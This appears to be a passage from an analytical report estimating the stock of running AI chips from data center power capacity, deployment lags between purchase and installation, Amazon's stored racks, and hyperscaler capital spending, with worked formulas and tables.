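The estimate for Anthropic starts from a less certain figure of 1.4 GW, which its rival OpenAI gave in a memo to investors. Anthropic uses Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Trainium2s, so the mix of chips is also harder to guess. But when Epoch AI raised the assumed share of power going to Trainium2 from 20% to 80%, the estimate fell by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e.

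When a company doesn't disclose a data center's power, analysts can estimate it from satellite images. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, and the cooling equipment that removes it is usually on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and uses that to estimate IT power. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. But it first estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for the building's size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Epoch AI now believes that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

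### Capacity is not energy

Gigawatts measure the rate at which a site can use electricity. Energy statistics usually give the amount used over a year, in terawatt-hours (TWh). A site drawing one gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 TWh.

The IEA projects that the world's data centers will use about 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. Their average power draw would rise from 55 GW to 108 GW. These figures cover all data centers, including the many that mostly host websites, company databases and stored files. The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centers to triple over the same period, after a 50% increase in 2025.

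Estimating the number of AI chips from a figure like 485 TWh requires knowing AI's share of the energy and the chips' average power draw. A chip's rated power is a maximum, and Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers use 60–80% of their power capacity on average. At that rate, a site with a gigawatt of facility power would use 5.3 to 7 TWh a year. Calculating the number of chips from that energy as if they always ran at rated power would give a count 20–40% too low.

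These figures can be roughly checked against an estimate of AI's share of data center electricity. Powering all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take 30 GW. If their total power doubled over that year, it averaged about 22 GW. At 70% of capacity, the chips would have used about 130 TWh, or 27% of the IEA's total. *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), from EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, puts AI's share of data center electricity in the United States at 15–25%. The two shares are reasonably close, considering that the 30 GW includes chips that had not yet been switched on.

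A site's power capacity limits how many chips it can run, because the site must be able to supply all of them when they are busy at once. Average draw matters for electricity bills and energy statistics. Adjusting the chip count for average draw would count idle hours twice, because fleet utilisation already includes them.

### Power caps and crowded sites

Operators can reserve less than a chip's full rated power by setting a lower power limit. Every modern GPU has such a limit and slows its clock when it reaches it, which is one cause of the clock swings that Pedersen and colleagues measured. A slower clock lets the chip run at a lower voltage, so its power use falls faster than its speed. Text generation often slows very little, because memory speed limits it anyway.

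A site can run more chips if each chip's power is capped. In a technical article about its MaxLPS software, Nvidia reports tests on GB200 racks running Kimi K2.5, a large open model. Operators normally reserve 125 kilowatts (kW) for each of these racks. MaxLPS cut this to 90 kW without reducing the rack's output, so the same supply could power 39% more racks. For Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, the reserved power fell from 136 to 101 kW.

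Part of the saving comes from the software moving unused power between racks, which rarely all need their maximum at once. In Nvidia's example, a 540 kW site has 170 kW reserved but unused, enough for another rack.

At 90 kW per rack, each GB200 needs 1,250 W of server power instead of the 1,833 W that Epoch AI uses. One gigawatt of IT power would then run about 700,000 GB200s, with a combined peak speed of 1.8 million H100e. But the chips couldn't all run at peak speed at once without exceeding the power supply. Theoretical compute rises by nearly half, while usable compute rises by less, at least for work that keeps the arithmetic units busy. An analyst who uses the lower power figure should also expect lower utilisation.

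Training benefits less than inference because it keeps power draw high. Nvidia expects a site that mainly trains models to start with fewer racks than MaxLPS would eventually allow. Training chips also tend to work and pause together, so their power draw peaks at the same time and the racks have less spare power to share. The IEA reports that server load in AI data centers repeatedly swings by more than 50% of rated capacity within a second. An operator that has installed more chips than its supply can run at full power needs batteries or very fast controls to handle such swings. The power-sharing part of MaxLPS is still a preview for developers, and Nvidia says it handles power emergencies only on a "best-effort basis".

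### Nvidia's 60% figure

*Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* (Cawley, October 2026) reported Nvidia's claim that as little as 60% of a data center's power goes to AI work. Nvidia's article on MaxLPS gives the figure as "about 60%" for "one representative power-budget view", which is a worked example for one site, not a summary of measurements from many.

The example starts with 100 MW from the grid. Facility overhead takes 20 MW and rack losses take 10 MW. Failures, restarts and checkpointing take another 10 MW. The remaining 60 MW goes to what Nvidia calls "AI load".

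Most of this 40% already appears elsewhere in an estimate of usable compute. Taking 20 MW out of 100 is equivalent to a PUE of 1.25. The rack losses probably overlap with server power, though Nvidia doesn't define them. Time lost to failures and restarts belongs to utilisation. Someone who has used the power formula and a measured fleet utilisation would therefore count most of these losses twice by also multiplying the result by 60%.

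Nvidia has also explained the missing 40% in different ways. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* attributes it to cooling and rack-level inefficiencies and doesn't mention failures. In another article, Nvidia writes that up to 40% can be lost before the power reaches the computing equipment, and lists cooling and overprovisioning (power that operators reserve but don't use). Losses from restarts don't fit that description, because they happen after the power reaches the chips. The 60% looks more like a convenient round number than the result of a consistent calculation.

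Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the figure. It promotes MaxLPS as a way to run up to 40% more GPUs on the same power. If customers run out of power before they run out of money, Nvidia's GPU sales depend on how many chips can run on each megawatt. Its chief executive told an investor conference that the company tracks "every single gigawatt of land, power and shell around the world", according to The Information's *How Nvidia Is Trying to Solve the Data Center Power Bottleneck*. The basic point about overheads is still sound. Epoch AI estimates that only 41% of a typical AI data center's peak power goes to the GPUs, and 63% to the servers as a whole.

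None of these percentages measures useful computation, because a GPU can draw a lot of power while it waits for data or repeats work lost in a crash. Uptime Institute's *The problem with energy per token* (2026) makes the similar point that the same AI cluster can produce very different amounts of output depending on how its operators configure and use it.

### How forecasters estimate AI's power use

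Forecasts of data center electricity differ partly because they measure different things. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* compares forecasts from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the IEA and EPRI. Berkeley Lab estimates how much electricity shipped equipment will use. The IEA extends that approach to the whole world. EPRI starts from construction projects and assumes that some proportion of them will open. The table also includes EPRI and Epoch AI's joint forecast, *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), and Berkeley Lab's latest figures, from *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026).

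| Forecast | Covers | Starts from | Treatment of utilisation | Result for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | All data centers, world | Equipment shipments | Average use | 950 TWh |
| Smith and colleagues | All data centers, US | Equipment shipments | 80% in training, 20% in inference | 649 TWh (521–843) |
| EPRI, 2026 | All data centers, US | Construction projects | Gradual ramp-up, peaks below stated capacity | 380–790 TWh |
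| EPRI with Epoch AI, 2025 | AI data centers, US | Chip deliveries, spending and data center plans | None, since it counts peak power | Over 50 GW |

Smith and colleagues define utilisation as the average computing load on a server, as a share of its maximum. They assume 80% for training, where jobs run for weeks, and 20% for inference, where demand varies with user activity. In their model, an idle server draws 20% of its rated power. If power rises linearly with load from that level to the rated maximum, a training server averages 84% of its rated power and an inference server 36%.

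The inference assumption strongly affects projected electricity use. When Smith and colleagues raise both idle power and inference utilisation to 30%, their projection for 2030 rises by a fifth, from 649 to 782 TWh. The number of servers stays the same, and so does the grid capacity they need, which is 148 GW if data centers use half of their connections on average.

Shipments of servers and AI chips are the other large uncertainty. In 2025 the IEA projected that US data centers would use about 430 TWh in 2030, a third less than Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh, although the methods are similar. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different expectations about how many servers and AI chips companies will buy. The Berkeley Lab figure equals 68% of the world total that the IEA now projects. It may be somewhat high, because Smith and colleagues assume that every custom AI chip, such as Google's TPU,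 goes to an American data center.

EPRI's range depends mainly on how many planned data centers open. Its low case includes most projects under construction and 25% of those in advanced planning. The high case includes all projects in both groups and 30% of those in early planning. Mytton thinks these figures show where developers want the grid to expand more than they predict consumption. EPRI similarly warns about announced capacity, because new sites take several years to fill and their peak demand usually stays well below the stated maximum.

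The forecasts also have quite different implications for compute. If the electricity use of AI-focused data centers triples between 2025 and 2030, as the IEA projects, it grows by about 25% a year. In the joint forecast with Epoch AI, AI capacity in the United States rises from 5 GW in 2025 to more than 50 GW in 2030, or at least 58% a year. EPRI assumes that hardware becomes 33–52% more efficient each year. Compute would then grow 1.7- to 1.9-fold a year on the IEA's path and 2.1- to 2.4-fold on the other. Sales of new computing capacity have been growing 2.5-fold. (Some of the efficiency gain comes from smaller number formats, so growth in H100e would be slower than these figures suggest.)

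The IEA's 950 TWh, like Berkeley Lab's figure, follows from an assumption about how much equipment companies will install, so it does not cap the number of chips. If chipmakers deliver more than assumed, and the sites can get the power, the electricity projection will rise. A power limit has to be based on supply, meaning the grid connections, generators and finished buildings that will exist by a given date. Of these sources, EPRI's list of projects comes closest to measuring that supply, though many of the projects may never open.

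## Chips that are bought but not yet switched on

The power formula gives the number of chips a site could run. The number it actually runs also depends on whether the racks have arrived, the building is finished and the power is connected. When sales are growing several-fold a year, even a short delay leaves a large share of all the chips ever sold idle.

### What a rack needs before it works

Many AI chips reach a data center already mounted in racks. Before a rack can work, the site needs a grid connection or its own generators, transformers to lower the voltage, and switchgear, the large switches and breakers that distribute the power safely. It also needs pumps and chillers to remove the heat. Technicians then cable the rack to the others and test it, since one faulty link can stall a job that runs on thousands of chips. Citrini Research, an investor newsletter, lists much of this equipment,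 along with batteries, fuel tanks and fire suppression, in its description of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. A late delivery of almost any of it can delay switching on the racks.

Empty floor space in conventional data halls is of limited use for AI chips. Racks in these halls draw 5–20 kW, but a rack of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs draws up to 142 kW, according to the consultancy Analysys Mason (2026). A hall built for 1,000 racks of 10 kW has enough power for only 70 GB300 racks at full draw. Installing even those would require new wiring and cooling, because the existing systems serve about 10 kW at each position. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, notes that many existing facilities would need extensive retrofits.

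National totals can hide such shortages. Suppose one site has power for 60,000 chips but cooling for 40,000, and another has power for 40,000 and cooling for 60,000. Together they have enough power and cooling for 100,000 chips, but each site can run only 40,000, for a total of 80,000. An estimate that adds up each resource across the country and takes the smallest total can therefore be too high, but never too low.

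A power surplus in one state doesn't help a site in another. In Mississippi, the utility Entergy warned Amazon that it would have to take the company's data centers off the grid at peak times to keep supplying other customers, according to The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning*.

Companies can rarely move the racks to somebody else's building either. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that the main US markets had 10.9 GW of data center capacity in the first half of 2026, with a vacancy rate of 1.4%. That left about 150 MW free, enough for roughly 1,000 GB300 racks.

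### Turning a delay into a reduction

The chips running today are the ones that companies had bought one deployment lag ago. If the stock multiplies by g each year and the lag is L years, then:

Share of sold chips that are running = 1 ÷ g^L

If the stock of purchased compute grows 3.3-fold a year and chips are switched on one quarter after purchase, 1 ÷ 3.3^0.25, or 74%, of the stock is switched on. Slower growth means the same lag leaves a smaller share switched off, because recent purchases make up less of the stock.

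| Deployment lag | Running share at 3.3-fold growth | Running share at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Half a quarter | 86% | 89% |
| One quarter | 74% | 80% |
| Two quarters | 55% | 63% |
| One year | 30% | 40% |

Epoch AI assumes a lag of 1.5 to 6 months between buying a chip and switching it on, with a median of about 3 months. Companies had bought roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If purchases grow 3.3-fold a year, the median lag implies that 15 million were running and 5 million were waiting. The shortest and longest lags give 17 million and 11 million running.

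Epoch AI acknowledges that there isn't much evidence for the range. Chipmakers often deliver to a company that builds servers, so the lag includes assembly and shipping as well as installation. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has reported about three months between delivery and first revenue, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But heating problems reportedly delayed many GB200 racks for months in early 2025, after cloud companies had received them.

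Epoch AI also argues that long delays would eventually reduce chip sales, so healthy sales suggest there was no severe bottleneck recently. This argument is reasonable over several years but weaker over a few quarters, because buyers may order chips they can't yet install to secure their place in the queue.

The lag implies a different share of running chips for each company. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025 and was running 69% of it, while Meta owned 2.31 million and was running about 75%. Google's share is lower because its stock grew faster. Together, the two companies would have had about 2.1 million H100e not yet running, more than OpenAI's whole fleet. Both shares are calculated from the assumed lag rather than measured.

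Using one lag for every chip also distorts the result. In an extreme case that Epoch AI describes, two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start almost immediately. If the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, 54% of all chips would then be running. A uniform lag of a year gives 30%, and a uniform lag of eight months, the average wait, gives only 45%. The share is higher with mixed lags because much of the stock is new, so the chips that start almost immediately add a lot to the number running.

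A constant lag lowers the number of running chips but not its growth rate. If the lag lengthened from three months to six during a year in which the stock of chips sold grew 2.5-fold, the stock of running chips would only double.

An estimate of a past year's output should correct for the lag between buying chips and running them, as well as for the growth of the stock during the year. If the stock grows 3.3-fold in a year, its average is 58% of the year-end total. With a one-quarter lag, 74% of that average stock is running, so the chips at work average 43% of the year-end total.

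An estimate based on power in use needs no deduction for chips that are not yet switched on. OpenAI's disclosed gigawatts cover only working capacity, so applying the 74% to them would subtract idle chips that were never counted.

### Amazon's stored racks

TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) summarises internal Amazon emails that Business Insider reported on in October 2026. The emails concern Early Rack Receipt, a process in which Amazon takes ownership of racks before they reach a data center. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, expected about $5 billion worth of GB300 racks in August and roughly $3 billion worth a month afterwards. Some of its US sites didn't have enough power to switch them on, so Amazon put racks in "intermediary" warehouses. One team complained that it had no clear forecast for installing them.

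An Amazon spokesperson called storing finished racks "best business practice" and denied that the company as a whole lacks a plan for installing them, according to SecurityDog (2026), in *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?*. This defence is partly plausible, because a company can install racks stored near a site as soon as the power arrives, and it may lose scarce hardware to a competitor if it waits to buy.

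Part of the change is in who pays while racks wait. Amazon used to pay once racks were in the data center, and its suppliers bore the cost until then, according to 龙's *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, a Chinese account of the Business Insider report. A rack is equally idle in Amazon's warehouse or a supplier's, so the new process doesn't by itself show that more chips are waiting.

Epoch AI's cost estimates allow a rough conversion from dollars to chips. An entry for Abilene in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) added 100,800 GPUs of the same generation, 206 MW of power and $7.8 billion of capital cost. Van Nieuwerburgh puts IT equipment at about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, which would be $5.2 billion here, or about $52,000 per GPU. At that price, Amazon's August racks held just under 100,000 GPUs, and each later month would add about 58,000, equal to 150,000 H100e.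 Amazon would need about 120 MW of new power every month to run them.

The value of the racks in storage depends on how long they stay there. If each month's $3 billion worth of racks waited three months, the warehouses would always hold $9 billion worth, even though every rack was on its way to a data center. If the racks waited a year, the warehouses would hold $36 billion worth.

A full warehouse may hold ordinary stock in transit or chips that cannot be switched on for lack of power. The difference matters because chips become outdated while they wait. A chip with a useful life of four years loses 6% of it in a three-month wait and half in a two-year wait.

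龙 gives reasons to expect longer waits. Plumbers and electricians are so scarce in West Texas that Amazon is paying to house them for two or three years while they finish its projects. AWS also has an internal dashboard, "Secured Power at Risk", that tracks transmission bottlenecks and contracts under which the company loses its grid allocation if a project misses its deadlines.

### The $200 billion estimate

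Zitron (2026), who writes a newsletter critical of the AI industry, estimates in *Where're All The AI Chips?* that companies have more than $200 billion worth of GPUs in warehouses. He argues that Nvidia's revenue growth comes almost entirely from speculative purchases and that buyers take years to install the chips.

The estimate draws on a line in company accounts called "construction in progress". Companies record the cost of an asset there until it is ready for use, then move it to a category such as buildings or servers and begin to depreciate it. The line can include uninstalled GPUs, but also half-built data halls, transformers, cooling equipment and interest on construction loans.

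Spending on these other items is large. *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace* (Downing, 2026) reports that this spending, which excludes servers and racks, rose 73% in a year. Epoch AI attributed 57% of the growth in Microsoft's physical assets in the second half of 2025 to IT equipment and 39% to buildings.

IT equipment probably makes up a smaller share of construction in progress than of spending, because a building is counted there throughout its construction, while a rack is counted only until it starts working. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on buildings that each take two years to finish, and $2 billion a year on racks that wait three months. At any time it will have about $1 billion in unfinished buildings and $0.5 billion in waiting racks. Racks make up two-thirds of its spending but only one-third of its construction in progress.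 If the racks waited a year, they would make up two-thirds of both. To estimate the value of idle GPUs from construction in progress, an analyst must therefore assume how long GPUs wait, which is the point in dispute.

Even so, Zitron's $200 billion is within what ordinary delays could produce worldwide with no chips stranded, though towards the high end. At the Abilene price, $200 billion would buy about 3.9 million GPUs, or 10 million H100e. If chip sales in 2026 are running at 2.5 times those of 2025, companies had bought roughly 37 million H100e by the end of September. A one-quarter lag would leave about 7 million of these not yet switched on, and a two-quarter lag about 12 million.

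The claim that installation takes years is much harder to reconcile with other evidence. Companies bought about 1.6 million H100e from 2022 to the end of 2023. If installation usually took two years, little more than those 1.6 million could have been running at the end of 2025. Yet Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million by then, Anthropic 1.19 million and SpaceXAI 0.64 million. These estimates are based on power capacity and known sites, so they don't assume that chips are switched on soon after they are sold. A minority of chips could still wait years to be installed.

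Zitron also cites evidence about Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, has spoken of chips "sitting in inventory" that the company can't plug in. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that only about 2 GW of Microsoft's 12 GW of capacity centres on AI chips. Zitron, working with a source, reached a similar figure of 1.993 GW for some 2.2 million chips, mostly H100s and H200s. That is only 906 W per chip, well below what an H100 needs with the rest of its server, so the figure may count only the chips' rated power. With servers and networking, 2.2 million H100s would need 3.2 GW, so some of the capacity that appears to be missing could be explained by how power is counted.

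Companies could settle much of this by splitting construction in progress into buildings and equipment, or by reporting how many GPUs they own and how many are running. Zitron complained in an earlier piece for Where's Your Ed At that the big cloud companies withhold basic facts about their data centers and that investors don't press them for the truth.

Depreciation is an indirect test of whether chips are sitting unused, because it starts when equipment goes into service. If purchases kept rising and depreciation fell further behind, unused chips would probably be piling up. In the accounts of CoreWeave (2026), second-quarter purchases of property and equipment were 2.6 times those of a year earlier, and depreciation and amortization were 2.5 times as high. These figures show no sign of a growing stock of unused chips, though CoreWeave is much smaller than Microsoft or Amazon. Large write-downs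 of unused chips would be strong evidence for Zitron's view.

Rental prices also make deliberate hoarding look unlikely. 龙 cites an index that put the price of renting a B200 at $6.01 an hour in October 2026, 40% above its low in January. A year of rent at that price comes to about $53,000, roughly the cost of one GB300 GPU with its share of the rack, though long contracts are usually cheaper. An owner with power available would lose a lot of money by leaving such a chip unused.

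### Are American data centers late?

Some chips in storage will stay unused if the buildings meant for them open late. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from April that up to half of the US data centers planned for 2026 might be delayed or cancelled. SemiAnalysis disputes such claims, arguing that people who make them take unfounded announcements at face value and misunderstand how construction and grid connections work. It agrees that delays occur, and names a permitting impasse at a STACK Infrastructure site for Oracle, a late Nebius project in New Jersey and late data centers from Core Scientific.

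The two positions are compatible if they concern different things. TechInsights expects the world to add more than 100 GW in five years, out of more than 200 GW companies have announced. If that forecast is right, up to half of all announced capacity will be late or never open, but we can infer little from this about buildings that already have walls and cooling equipment.

The evidence is more encouraging for sites that far along. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) identifies 40 campuses with more than 24 GW in advanced construction, all due for delivery in 2027. Most are more than half finished, with outdoor cooling and electrical equipment in place. The SemiAnalysis team forecasts more than 50 GW of new data center capacity that year, after allowing for late vendors and labour shortages. The investor Brad Gerstner expects about 25 GW. SemiAnalysis sells the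 data behind its forecast, but others can at least check whether the outdoor equipment is in place.

In November 2025, CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion, a cut of about 3% at the midpoint, because an outside developer was behind schedule (Fortune, 2025). In the second quarter of 2026, however, the company added nearly 500 MW of active power, increasing its total by almost half to 1.5 GW.

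SpaceXAI has also built quickly. The first 100,000 GPUs at its Colossus 1 site in Memphis were running in September 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that another 100,000 were running by February 2025.

Satellite images and permits can help check companies' dates. SpaceX reported 1.0 GW across both Memphis sites, including Colossus 2, at the end of March 2026 but gave no figure for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's satellite-based model suggests that Colossus 2 had only its first 110,000 GPUs in January, and Epoch AI puts the next 110,000 online by April. Counting that second batch as running at the end of December would have overstated SpaceXAI's compute by more than 40%.

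Epoch AI's log of such estimates can make construction look faster than it was. Its figure for Abilene rose from 421 MW to 824 MW between 28 October and 1 November 2026, but Epoch classes the first 197 MW of that rise as a revision of earlier estimates and only the remaining 206 MW as construction progress. Even that 206 MW probably took months to install, though it entered the log on a single day.

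The lag may also shorten. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think that memory and processor chips could replace data centers and power as the main constraint in 2027 or 2028. Buildings would then be ready before the racks, and the lag would shrink towards the time it takes to assemble, ship and test the racks. At 2.5-fold growth, cutting the lag from two quarters to half a quarter would raise the running share from 63% to 89%, or about 40% more working chips from the same sales.

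## How money limits compute, and when it should not be counted

Faster installation gets more out of the chips that companies have bought, but their budgets limit how many they buy. Most of the money is capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on assets that last for years, such as chips, buildings and power equipment. The number of chips a budget can buy is:

Chips bought = capex × share spent on AI × share of that spent on chips ÷ price per chip

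Companies publish their total capex, but an analyst usually has to estimate the other three inputs.

### Spending in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, according to company guidance collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon plans about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion.

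Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's figure also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). In the third quarter, its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending. An AI share of 80% for the four companies together is only a reasonable guess.

The share that goes to chips is better documented. Alphabet spent about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure on servers and networking, and the rest on data centers. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆涵之, 2026), a Chinese account of Microsoft's results, reports that the company put about three-quarters of its $45.2 billion in spending into short-lived assets, mainly processors and GPUs. These shares cover whole servers, including memory and ordinary processors, so dividing server spending by the price of a bare GPU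 would overestimate the number of chips. The price per chip has to include the other server parts.

### Cost per gigawatt and per H100-equivalent

The industry usually quotes data center costs per gigawatt, and estimates range from $30 billion to $60 billion. In November 2025 Epoch AI put the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The broker Bernstein estimated $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article. Nvidia's figure was $50–60 billion, which Bernstein thought reflected later generations of GPUs.

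Epoch AI's and Bernstein's cost estimates are much closer per rack than per gigawatt. A rack of 72 GB200 GPUs uses about 132 kW of server power, so Epoch AI's figure works out to $5.8 million per rack, compared with Bernstein's $5.9 million. At $35 billion per gigawatt, Bernstein's rack cost corresponds to about 169 kW per rack, so its gigawatt probably includes cooling and other overheads.

A third estimate covers only the hardware. In *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025), by Patel and Dean, the price of a GB200 rack is $3.9 million. Each rack has the peak speed of about 182 H100s, which gives these costs:

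| Estimate | Hardware per rack | Everything per rack | Hardware per H100e | Everything per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $4.0 million | $5.8 million | $21,700 | $31,900 |
| Bernstein | $3.4 million | $5.9 million | $18,700 | $32,400 |
| Patel and Dean | $3.9 million | – | $21,400 | – |

Epoch AI's entry for the Abilene campus works out at a similar $30,600 per H100e with everything included.

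With the midpoint of the four companies' guidance and Epoch AI's hardware price, the formula gives:

$730 billion × 0.80 × 0.65 ÷ $21,700 ≈ 17.5 million H100e

The result is quite uncertain. An AI share of 70%, a hardware share of 60% and a price of $25,000 per H100e would give 12 million H100e, while 90%, 75% and $18,000 would give 27 million. Google's and Amazon's own chips probably cost less per H100e than Nvidia's, which would raise the total. Higher memory prices, which Microsoft mentioned, would lower it.

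Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that global AI capex will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026. At the same hardware share and price, that would buy 30 million H100e a year. As a rough check, extrapolating from past chip sales gave more than 25 million for 2026, which is compatible with this estimate.

### Why a year's capex is not a year's chips

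The calculation above assumes that 2026 capex pays for chips delivered in 2026. However, some of that money pays for equipment that arrived in late 2025, and some pays for land, turbines and buildings for chips bought later. Among the large sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years.

When budgets are growing, paying for buildings early lowers the share of each year's capex that goes on chips. Suppose hardware makes up 68% of a site's cost, as Epoch AI estimates, and companies pay for each building a year before its chips. If spending grows 70% a year, then for every $68 companies spend on chips this year, they spend another $54 on buildings for next year's chips. Chips make up only 56% of the year's capex, so an analyst who used the 68% would overestimate the number of chips by about a fifth.

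Capex also leaves out some capacity that companies will use. Meta owns 20% of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, expected to cost $41 billion, and other investors put up the remaining 80%. Meta will lease the finished sites from 2028 and 2029. Alphabet buys some chips to resell in complete TPU systems, and these count as inventory rather than capex. Its inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

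Contracts for future purchases are easy to mistake for current spending. Alphabet has $924 billion in purchase commitments and $152 billion in leases yet to start and other obligations. Together these are more than five times its 2026 capex, but they extend past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

Capex can also fall for reasons other than a shortage of money. Microsoft cut its 2026 capex forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). A forecaster who subtracts chips for late buildings and then subtracts more because capex fell counts the same delay twice.

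### Cheaper chips and replacements

A fixed budget buys more compute each year because AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective annually, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the same budget would buy 2.2 times as many H100e after three years. If capex also grows 70% a year, compute purchases grow 2.2-fold annually (1.7 × 1.3). In 2025, new compute grew 2.7-fold while the largest cloud companies raised capex by about 70%. That would mean compute per dollar rose nearly 60%, though part of the growth in compute may have come from companies moving money from other projects to AI.

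Growth in compute purchases would slow sharply if analysts' forecasts proved right. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows capital spending by hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, at $777 billion in 2026, about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and $1.1–1.2 trillion in each of the next three years. If compute per dollar rose 30% a year, they would buy 4.4 times as much compute in 2030 as in 2026, compared with 39 times if purchases grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent trend in chip sales. But analysts' forecasts have been much too low even for the year in progress. The consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to figures compiled by Reuters and reported by The Next Web (2026).

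Part of each year's spending only replaces chips that owners retire. If purchases of compute multiply by g each year and chips last L years, then:

Share of purchases that replaces retired compute = 1 ÷ g^L

| Growth in purchases | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 4 years | Chips last 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 6% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 1.45-fold a year | 33% | 23% | 11% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

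The middle row is the average growth implied by Vanguard's figures. At that rate, a forecaster has to set aside a third of purchases for replacements if chips are expected to last three years, but only a ninth if they are expected to last six. Alphabet depreciates its servers and networking equipment over six years, while Patel and Dean expect owners to replace chips every three years because newer ones make them obsolete. Replacement is cheaper than expansion because the new chips can use much of the old ones' building and power supply.

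The annual cost of a data center also depends heavily on how long its chips last. Epoch AI estimates that a site with one gigawatt of IT power, filled with GB200s, costs about $8.5 billion a year when the purchase costs are spread over the life of the equipment and the cost of capital is included. The cost would rise to $13 billion a year if the hardware lasted three years, and fall to $7 billion if it lasted seven.

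### Counting the money limit twice

A count of chips sold needs no deduction for lack of money, because buyers have already paid for every chip in it. Suppose factories could make 30 million H100e in a year but buyers could afford only 24 million, or 80%. Sales records would show 24 million. Multiplying those sales by 80% to account for lack of money would give 19 million and remove nearly 5 million H100e that had been bought.

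The world's stock of chips is the same whether or not the buyers borrowed to pay for them. If a buyer later goes bankrupt, its lenders can sell the chips or rent them out.

Purchased chips can still sit unused if the owner can't afford to finish the building. Epoch AI's figure of $14 billion per gigawatt for everything except computing hardware comes to about $10,000 per H100e, so housing a large delivery of chips is expensive. But an estimate that allows for a long enough deployment lag already accounts for these chips.

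Once the building is finished, money is unlikely to keep chips switched off. Epoch AI models a one-gigawatt site with an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a PUE of 1.14 and average power use of 71% of capacity. The yearly electricity bill would be about $590 million, or 6 cents per H100e per hour. Even if a chip could earn only 50 cents an hour, its owner would do better to run it than to leave it idle, although that income might never repay the purchase price.

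Capital does belong in forecasts of future purchases, unless they start from capex and so already include the limit.

Adding up different companies' spending can also count money twice when one company rents computing from another. *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) reports, from Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, that the company has committed at least $389.9 billion to computing from Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and others. Those suppliers buy the chips with their capex and recover the cost from Anthropic's payments, so adding Anthropic's commitments to the suppliers' capex would count many of the same chips twice.

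### From spending to compute

An analyst can also work backwards from a company's spending to the compute it uses. This works best for companies that rent their chips, because a rental price already covers the building, the electricity and the supplier's profit:

H100e in use = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI uses this method to estimate Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Spending was rising fast, so the rate at the end of 2024 was well above that year's average. Steady exponential growth would put it at about $4 billion a year. Epoch AI lowers this to $3.58 billion because growth probably sped up later in 2025.

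For the price, Epoch AI starts from one-year H100 rentals, which fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to just over $2 during 2024. Anthropic probably paid less, since it had longer contracts and used cheaper Google and Amazon chips. Epoch AI settles on $1.95:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e

The 90% interval runs from 145,000 to 298,000. Dividing the whole year's $2.5 billion by the same price would have given 146,000, which is closer to Anthropic's 2024 average than to what it had at the end of the year.

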